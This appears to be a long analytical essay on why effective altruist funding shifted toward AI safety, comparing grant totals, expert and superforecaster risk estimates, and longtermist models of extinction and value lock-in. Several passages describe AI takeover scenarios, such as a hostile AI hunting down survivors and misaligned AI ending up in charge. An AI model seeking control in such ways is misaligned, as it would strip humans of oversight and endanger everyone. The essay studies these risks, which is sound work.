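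Individual cases are more convincing. In its annual review for 2016, 80,000 Hours said its advice had led one person to a job at a leading AGI company and another to one at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It had also found a machine-learning researcher to mentor people entering the field, so practical help may have mattered as much as the ranking. Separating the two effects would require comparing people who received the advice with similar people who did not, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

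## How much of the money and effort goes to AI?

In 2025, AI received about 84% of what the largest funder spent on AI and biosecurity combined, a little over a third of what effective altruist funders gave to all causes, and less than 0.2% of what Americans gave to charity. These approximate figures differ so much because each compares roughly the same few hundred million dollars with a different total.

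### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving provides most of the money. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

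| Period | AI grants | AI's share of AI and biosecurity | AI's share of all the funder's giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | about $330 million | not available | about 12% |
| 2024 | $168 million | 85% | 26% |
| 2025 | $351 million | 84% | 35% |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | about 87% | about half |

The first row combines the early years. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put the total by 2023 at $330 million, or about $40 million a year from 2016. The 12% comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, and is the least reliable number in the table. For the later rows, the funder's total giving was over $650 million in 2024, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Coefficient Giving*, and over $1 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Smith reported that it was on track to give $2 billion that year.

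AI's share of the whole budget roughly doubled in two years, but its share of the catastrophic-risk budget barely changed. Biosecurity grants grew about fivefold over the same period, almost as fast as AI grants. The 87% figure probably overstates AI's share slightly, because it compares a full year of AI grants with part of a year of biosecurity grants.

The 35% for 2025 may be too low, because the funder describes its AI figure as covering technical safety, security and field-building, without mentioning policy. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that the funder also approved over $400 million for people and farm animals that year. Adding AI and biosecurity brings the total to about $816 million. That leaves nearly $200 million of the year's giving unaccounted for, some of which may have gone to AI policy.

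A count of the funder's public grants for 2025 gives a slightly different total of about $400 million for AI safety, across 226 grants. It includes everything listed in the AI fund and in a general fund for catastrophic risks, though some of the general fund's work isn't about AI. It also misses grants that the funder keeps private. The $351 million and $400 million figures are therefore not really in conflict, and either is good enough for estimating rough shares.

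Grants for technical AI safety research, a narrower category, grew faster, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter. The funder also warned in the letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations takes a lot of staff time and moves little money at first. But in August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety overall, slightly more than in all of 2025.

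Some of this growth is money that grantees will spend later. The 2026 commitments include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. When a funder makes several multi-year grants at once, its giving will appear to have grown faster than the work it pays for.

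### The other funders

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that rate, it would grow by about $350 million over 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller but easier to break down. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations the fund supported that year by what they had worked on in the previous two years. About 86% of the $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Other catastrophic risks, which would include nuclear war, received an estimated $161,000, or 0.5%. The analyst had to decide how to classify organisations that do several kinds of work, but even the highest estimate for these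 other risks was $292,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million. It was open to individuals and new groups that larger funders often overlooked. Its remit covered the long-term future in general, but *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that it focused mostly on AI risk in its last few years. Its managers closed it in 2026, and the organisation that housed it replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI, partly because its staff have little expertise in them. The sums are small, but people seeking grants for nuclear work unrelated to AI now have one fewer funder to apply to.

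The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and a rough guess is that a quarter of this will go to AI safety. The guess depends on what counts as AI safety, because the foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

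Adding Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funders brings the total for AI safety to between $500 million and $550 million in 2025, and to perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another's programmes. The field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose share of the total falls from about 70% to about 56% even as its grants nearly triple.

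### Three denominators

AI's share looks largest when measured against catastrophic-risk funding. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave about 85% of that funding to AI in 2025, although they count differently and have different donors. Nuclear war receives very little. Coefficient Giving has dedicated funds for AI and biosecurity but none for nuclear risk. Its remaining catastrophic-risk work goes through a third fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which has given over $400 million in total and also concentrates on AI and biology.

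GiveWell is the main funder to add when estimating AI's share of all effective altruist money. It committed $418 million in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Roughly $100 million of this probably came from Coefficient Giving, which had pledged $300 million over three years. With that money counted only once, the combined total for Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and the smaller AI funders is about $1.5 billion, and AI's share is 34% to 38%. The true share is probably lower, because this total leaves out many donors who give mainly to global health, animals or climate.

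It is hard to say which donors belong in this total. Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025), the most careful attempt to track it over time, combines the grant databases of four funders with summary figures from an animal charity evaluator, removing duplicates and adjusting for inflation. One reader objected that most of the money reaching charities that effective altruists favour may come from funders outside the databases. Many donors paid for malaria nets before effective altruism existed and still do, and counting them would shrink AI's share again.

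AI safety receives a tiny share of all philanthropic money. Alexander Berger told Smith that $40 billion a year would be less than 10% of American giving, which puts the total above $400 billion. AI safety funding in 2025 was less than 0.15% of that, and even $1.8 billion would be less than 0.5%. Coefficient Giving, across all its causes, gave about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation in 2025. AI therefore dominates only a small part of philanthropy, too small to deprive the world's charities of much money.

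The proportions could change quickly. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would amount to about $37 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings to produce the world's largest charitable organisations.

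Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and the shares could lose most of their value before anyone donates them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how the field would cope if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, the field has the most money when investors are most confident in the companies it worries about.

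### People and attention

Spending figures understate how much the AI safety workforce has grown. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a $250,000 grant to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it ran several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepted 4% to 7% of applicants, and reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time on AI safety and security. That figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the programme, since people apply because they already want such jobs.

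This growth fits 80,000 Hours' estimates, which imply that the field's workforce grew by a factor of a few tens between 2017 and 2026. Annual funding grew at least fiftyfold between 2017 and 2025, from about $10 million to more than $500 million. Funding has grown somewhat faster than the workforce, which would explain why funders now complain about a shortage of staff and founders.

The shortage extends to the funders. About 70 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety, so $1 billion a year works out to around $14 million each. The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit unused for another year. Coefficient Giving has responded by letting most grants go ahead once one person besides the investigator approves them. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new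 institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. This speed makes sense if powerful AI is a few years away, but it gives anyone who doubts a grant less time to object.

### Did AI displace other causes?

When Rubens first added up the grants, he thought total giving had declined since 2022 and that AI was drawing money away from global health. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database lacked perhaps half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that his first version left out Longview and Founders Pledge, a group that advises entrepreneurs on giving. With the missing grants included, the decline disappeared, and Rubens withdrew some of his conclusions.

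His figures up to 2024 don't show AI taking money from other causes. According to a comparison in the comments, giving to global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, to longtermist causes by 13%, and to animal welfare by 23%. If AI were displacing other causes, longtermist causes would normally have gained money while the others lost it. A simpler explanation is that everyone had less to give after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and effective altruism lost one of its two largest donors.

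These swings were large. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2020 and $300 million in 2021, and tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. According to *EA Funds*, a discussion of grant data on the Effective Altruism Forum, the plan fell through partly because of FTX. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy pledged an average of only $100 million a year.

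Global health funding was tight while AI grants were growing. In 2024 and 2025 Open Philanthropy also set a higher standard for global health grants than it had in 2022 and 2023, so it turned down work it would once have supported. Some of the AI money might have reached global health if nobody had cared about AI. But because Open Philanthropy gives each moral outlook its own budget, it is at least as likely that the money would have gone to biosecurity or stayed invested.

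The squeeze ended in July 2026, when the funder raised that year's allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It mainly expected much more charitable money in the coming years and wanted charities to grow in time to use it (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Faster AI progress was a secondary reason. If AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that global health needs less charity later, so a donor with a fixed sum should spend it sooner.

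In November the commitment grew again, to $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever was $212 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a third more than its largest AI safety grant. In October it also promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies.

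By 30 November, however, the funder had made only $373 million in grants on GiveWell's advice that year, compared with an expected $1 billion or more for AI. AI is therefore well ahead in grants already made, while global health has the larger public pledge for the next two years. If the funder keeps its pledges, AI's share of its budget could fall in 2027 even if AI grants continue to grow.

Displacement is easier to see among the smaller catastrophic risks. Rubens looked at Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants separately and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for everything else was about the same as in the previous five years or so. A reader found this hard to reconcile with deep cuts at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, and with the shrinking of both the Cambridge centre on existential risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Rubens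 replied that his breakdown left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, which now give little to such groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to support more work on nuclear war and general resilience, and some of its grantees have switched to AI.

Funding for AI has grown alongside funding for biosecurity and global health, and has probably taken money from nuclear risk and general disaster preparedness. Even where no budget has fallen, the money spent on AI could have been spent on something else. Coefficient Giving now funds health work that saves a year of healthy life for about $100. At that price, $1 billion would save ten million healthy years, though the cheapest opportunities would run out before a donor had spent it all. People who think the AI money is well spent have to believe that it does more good than the same money would do if spent on health.

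## Why did AI outrank nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

Astronomical stakes are a reason to prevent human extinction from any cause. Bostrom argued that, even on his most conservative assumptions, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Thorstad quotes this figure in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, and thinks such estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. But the right figure, whatever it is, is the same whether the risk being reduced is from AI, nuclear war or asteroids.

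Greaves and MacAskill's figures for asteroids and pandemics show this. The table lists them scaled to $1 billion of spending, along with the 1-in-100,000 chance from their discussion of fanaticism, treated as if it were an estimate for AI safety. It shows results for both 10²⁴ and 100 trillion future lives.

| Cause | Risk reduction per $1 billion | Lives saved per $100, if 10²⁴ are at stake | Lives saved per $100, if 100 trillion are at stake |
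|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 360 billion | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemics | 1 in 550 million | 200 million | 0.02 |
| AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 100 |

AI leads pandemic prevention by a factor of about 5,000 in each of the last two columns. This lead comes entirely from the assumed risk reduction, and the evidence for those assumptions is very uneven. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but nobody has measured how much $1 billion reduces the risk from AI.

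### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison of the risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his own estimates of the chance that each threat causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
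| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total risk in Ord's estimates. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could put engineered pandemics ahead of AI, but they would not bring nuclear war or climate change near the top.

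Ord had fairly solid reasons for some of his low risk estimates. Humanity has survived natural hazards for so long that the chance of one ending it in any given century must be tiny. Warming of 10 to 20°C might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth, and Ord thought even that much warming might well not cause an existential catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter that followed. A hostile AI, by contrast, might hunt down survivors.

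AI ranks above nuclear war mainly because it seems more likely to kill everyone. This difference matters less if the survivors of a nuclear war would never recover their population, as some economic models of fertility imply.

Ord's high figure for AI is harder to justify. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he was struck by how much is unknown, including what form a very powerful system would take, when it would arrive and how its values might differ from ours. This uncertainty justifies a wide range of estimates, but a high estimate also needs an argument that things are likely to go wrong. Ord put the risk at about 1 in 5 if AGI arrives this century, so his overall figure of 1 in 10 implies roughly an even chance that it does.

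It is also unclear which risks the 1 in 10 covers. Ord mostly describes an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if his figure leaves out the last two, his estimate of the total risk from AI should be higher.

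### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on various threats. Participants had to make forecasts, explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another, and they could earn money for doing this well. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds.

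The table gives the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The pathogen figures come from a separate post-tournament survey, which Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts on that threat |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
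| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups ranked AI first, although the experts' estimate of its risk was eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups estimated that AI was only about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, whereas Ord estimated that it was a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Part of that difference may come from Ord's broader definition, which includes permanent dystopia. If the risk from AI is only five times as large, the case for prioritizing it is fairly fragile, because nuclear work would be equally cost-effective if each dollar removed five times as large a share of the risk.

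The tournament also gives some support to the idea that an AI disaster would be unusually likely to kill everyone. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their probability of extinction from AI was 18% of that figure. The equivalent ratio was 1% or 2% for engineered pathogens and about 0.2% for natural ones. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals thought. Among AI experts, the ratio for AI was a quarter (3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe), but among biosecurity experts, the ratio for engineered pathogens was a third (1% and 3%). Only seven biosecurity experts answered the final survey, but their answers are a reason to doubt that AI disasters are unusually likely to end in extinction.

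The experts and superforecasters disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be as well as whether it was coming. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

There are reasons to discount both groups' forecasts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. He also thought many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype.

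McCluskey was right about the progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The result makes the superforecasters look worse on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions with known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on those questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

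*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed. It found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. An extreme forecast about 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is very powerful would make the same forecasts.

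### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates from the institute's latest expert panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. If AI progress is slow, meaning that AI is just a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert estimates a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The estimate rises to 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

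The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one. So if AI advances quickly, it outweighs all other causes combined, even for large disasters that leave survivors. The experts' 10% is no higher than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The panels differ, so individual experts may have changed their minds, but four years of fast progress have not produced an obvious rise in expert estimates.

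People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The organisers had invited people who already took the problem seriously, so the figure is better evidence of the field's views than of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a broader survey of 272 AI experts, but they were rating 24 risks from AI, so their answers can't be used to rank AI against nuclear war.

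### What the numbers rest on

Forecasters can start from history when they estimate the risk of a natural pandemic. Several teams in the tournament looked at how often diseases had killed over 1% of humanity within five years, and estimated a 20% to 24% chance of it happening again by 2100. They then adjusted for modern medicine, and the superforecasters settled on about 4%.

Past wars also provide some data, but the estimated risk of extinction depends on how one extrapolates to disasters far larger than any so far. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical curves to past conflict deaths. Some curves imply a substantial annual chance of extinction, but the paper's preferred curves, fitted to the deadliest wars, imply an astronomically small one. Most of those wars predate nuclear weapons.

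There is no such record for AI, so people multiply judgements about a series of steps, as Carlsmith did, or go by an overall impression. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of a question can change estimates almost as much. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the tournament's organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Nobody has tested whether this also happens with experts.

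Picking the largest of several rough estimates creates a further bias. Suppose ten threats each have a true probability of 0.1%, and a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest of the ten estimates will then usually be around 3%, about thirty times too high, even though all ten threats are equally likely. AI's place at the top of so many lists is some evidence against pure chance, but that evidence is weaker because the people who make the lists have read one another's work.

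AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that such forecasts are useless to governments. That seems right for anyone who needs to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and it has no better ones to use. The ranking is more reliable than the probabilities, since even the sceptical superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

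### Neglect, timing and a possible cure

Longtermists also favoured AI because it was more neglected than climate change or nuclear weapons. AI safety has since grown so much that pandemics are now more neglected relative to their estimated risk, at least among longtermist donors. Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety in 2025 as to biosecurity, while Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics.

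Timing is a clearer reason to prioritise AI. If the risk of nuclear war is about the same in every decade, a donor who misses this decade can help in the next, but there may be no second chance to align the first superintelligence. This argument depends on forecasts that superintelligence could arrive soon. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of existing by 2030, while the experts gave it 9%.

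Finally, a superintelligence that does what people want might reduce the other risks by designing vaccines, detecting secret weapons programmes and perhaps keeping the peace. By contrast, nobody expects avoiding nuclear war to make the world safer from asteroids. Longtermists sometimes treat AI's potential to reduce other risks as a bonus, but the value of their whole project may depend on it.

### If the danger never ends

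In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

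Now suppose somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival secures this century's value and the expected value of everything after it, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk starts high or low. Cutting it from 20% to 10% gains half a century's worth of value, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also means that whoever survives will probably not last long. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

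In Thorstad's model, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth the same whatever the source of the risk, so the result does not change how AI ranks against nuclear war or the other threats. It matters when longtermists compare AI with poverty or malaria. In Thorstad's example, cutting this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, which may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

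He then tries to rescue the astronomical figures. Prevention is worth more if each century is more valuable than the last, but high risk still limits the gain. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. If every century carries a 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century, compared with about 5 million times if the risk is 0.02%. Reducing risk in every future century doesn't help much either. Permanently cutting a 20% risk to 18% is worth five-ninths of a century.

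### What the large estimates assume

Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, was an early philosophical defence of longtermism. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. His premise is about humanity's survival in general, so AI is one example of something that could cut the future short, like nuclear war. AI has a more specific role in Greaves and MacAskill's argument, because they think shaping it could also improve a future in which people survive.

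Both arguments depend on a future that is likely to be long. The average risk per century would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million for humanity to have even the 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years that Greaves and MacAskill suppose. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied to every century, the chance of lasting just 5,000 years would be about 1 in 9,000.

Ord and many other longtermists therefore believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will fall very low if we survive it. Thorstad accepts that this could make the stakes astronomical again, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the danger ends.

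| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

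Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting all countries would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to their governments, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have done with some kinds of pollution. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas longtermists worry mainly about technology. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but an AI that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars.

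### AI as both the danger and the way out

The remaining possibility is aligned superintelligence. In a footnote, Thorstad cites Bostrom's suggestion that AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks, but he sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. This is the most important gap in his argument, because many of the longtermists he criticises expect AI to end the dangerous period.

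The constant-risk model also fits AI less well than it fits nuclear war. Countries that avoid a nuclear war this century will still have their weapons in the next, but people may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. On its own, this difference adds little to the case for prioritizing AI. If AI carries a one-off risk of 10% and Ord's other risks together stay at about 8% per century, the future after AI is worth only about a dozen centuries. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth, to 9%, would then gain about a tenth of a century.

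The result is very different if an aligned superintelligence also cuts the other risks to one in a million per century. The future after AI is then worth about a million centuries, and removing a tenth of the AI risk gains about 9,000 centuries. The longtermist case therefore depends on AI being both the main danger of this century and the reason to expect later centuries to be safe.

The claim that AI could take over the world and the claim that it could abolish war and engineered disease for millions of years both require AI to become extraordinarily powerful. The argument isn't circular, because one could accept either claim and reject the other, but someone who doubts the first should also doubt the second. Thorstad's scepticism about an intelligence explosion therefore weakens both claims, and with them the case for prioritising AI risk.

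Alignment might not be enough to bring safety, either. Rival governments that each had an obedient superintelligence could use it to build new weapons as well as new defences. A single authority strong enough to prevent this could become a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe. If a safe period follows the time of perils, preventing a nuclear war before then is also far more valuable than Thorstad's simple model suggests. Because this reasoning raises the value of preventing every extinction risk, AI's top ranking still depends on its higher probability.

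The best reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows what the future risk will be. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought at least ten times too high. If the risk is constant, humanity would be expected to survive 1,000 years at Stern's figure and 10,000 years at a risk ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as if the risk were certain to be 0.018% a year. The lower risk accounts for most of this average because humanity would be expected to survive ten times longer under it.

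The same reasoning applies to AI. Even with only a 1% probability of the safe future described above, removing a tenth of the AI risk adds about 90 centuries of expected value. So Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, not just unproven. He would probably reply that 1% is already generous. In *#18 David Thorstad*, a podcast episode recorded by Pierson and Gibert, he placed the time of perils among the speculative ideas that lack the kind of evidence he admired in effective altruism's work on poverty and health. He is right that there is no comparable evidence that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude. Longtermists can reply that there is none against it either, but their case then depends on how much weight to give a small and largely made-up probability.

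## How did the concern widen from extinction to lock-in, power and digital minds?

Humanity could lose most of the value of its future without going extinct. Suppose the slave-owning governments of 1700 had made their laws and beliefs permanent. Later generations might have cured every disease and settled other planets, but a large share of them would still have been slaves. Under Bostrom's definition, that would have been an existential catastrophe. If such a future were worth 30% as much as the one people would otherwise have had, causing it would be as bad as running a 70% risk of extinction.

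The early arguments about AI mostly concerned a machine that kills people or takes control from them. In the 2020s, longtermists focused more on what could go wrong if everyone survived and the machines followed their owners' instructions.

### How a society could stop changing

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought this worry to a general readership. His case for longtermism is that future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can improve their lives. The last premise is the hardest to defend, because the effects of most actions fade. MacAskill therefore looks for changes that are very important, long-lasting and would not have happened anyway. He thinks the abolition of slavery may be one, since he doubts that economic progress alone would have ended slavery. He compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may one day set,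 and he thinks AGI could cause it to set.

Karnofsky had used a similar idea to argue that this could be the most important century in history. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he admitted that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later supplied much of the missing detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long report written with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

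Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start with why governments have not lasted. Foreign armies invade, leaders grow old and die, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or citizens rebel. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. For a regime to have an even chance of surviving a million years, its annual risk of falling could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. They argue in four steps that AGI could make this possible.

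1. The regime stores its goals exactly. A written constitution can't settle cases that its authors never imagined, but a regime could preserve a whole artificial mind that understands the goals and ask it to rule on new cases. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.
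2. AI systems replace the people on whom the regime depends. They don't age, and they can do every essential job, from commanding troops to running power stations.
3. The systems check one another for drift. An AI that learns about the world might gradually change its values, so the regime regularly resets its systems to a tested state. For a hard decision it starts up several fresh copies of the original mind, gives each a different summary of the case, and lets them argue.
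4. The regime suppresses rivals. It keeps spare copies of everything important around the world, so no local disaster can destroy it, and it assigns AI systems to watch anyone who might build a dangerous weapon or a competing state.

The last step would have been far too expensive in 2022. Renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the price would be under $90 a year.

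Finnveden and his co-authors claim that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone will build one. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens. They also point out that some lock-in would be good. People might want to make basic human rights permanent, or build institutions that only voting or moral reflection can change.

The third step is the weakest. Majority voting works well when errors are independent, but copies of one AI share its blind spots, and an argument that persuades one copy to reinterpret "democracy" may persuade them all. The regime could respond by banning philosophy, or even by halting technology so that no new cases arise. That would make its values more stable but leave it less able to cope with surprises. If it never developed space travel, it also could not outlast the Earth.

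The mechanism also assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a regime without rivals would need only human-level systems and could spend decades testing them. If nobody solves the problem and companies keep building stronger systems, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would not be a return to normal history.

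The fourth step works only for a regime that already dominates the world. The argument explains how a world government could last for ever, but includes much less about how one would come to exist, which is a subject of research on AI and power.

### Seizing power without followers

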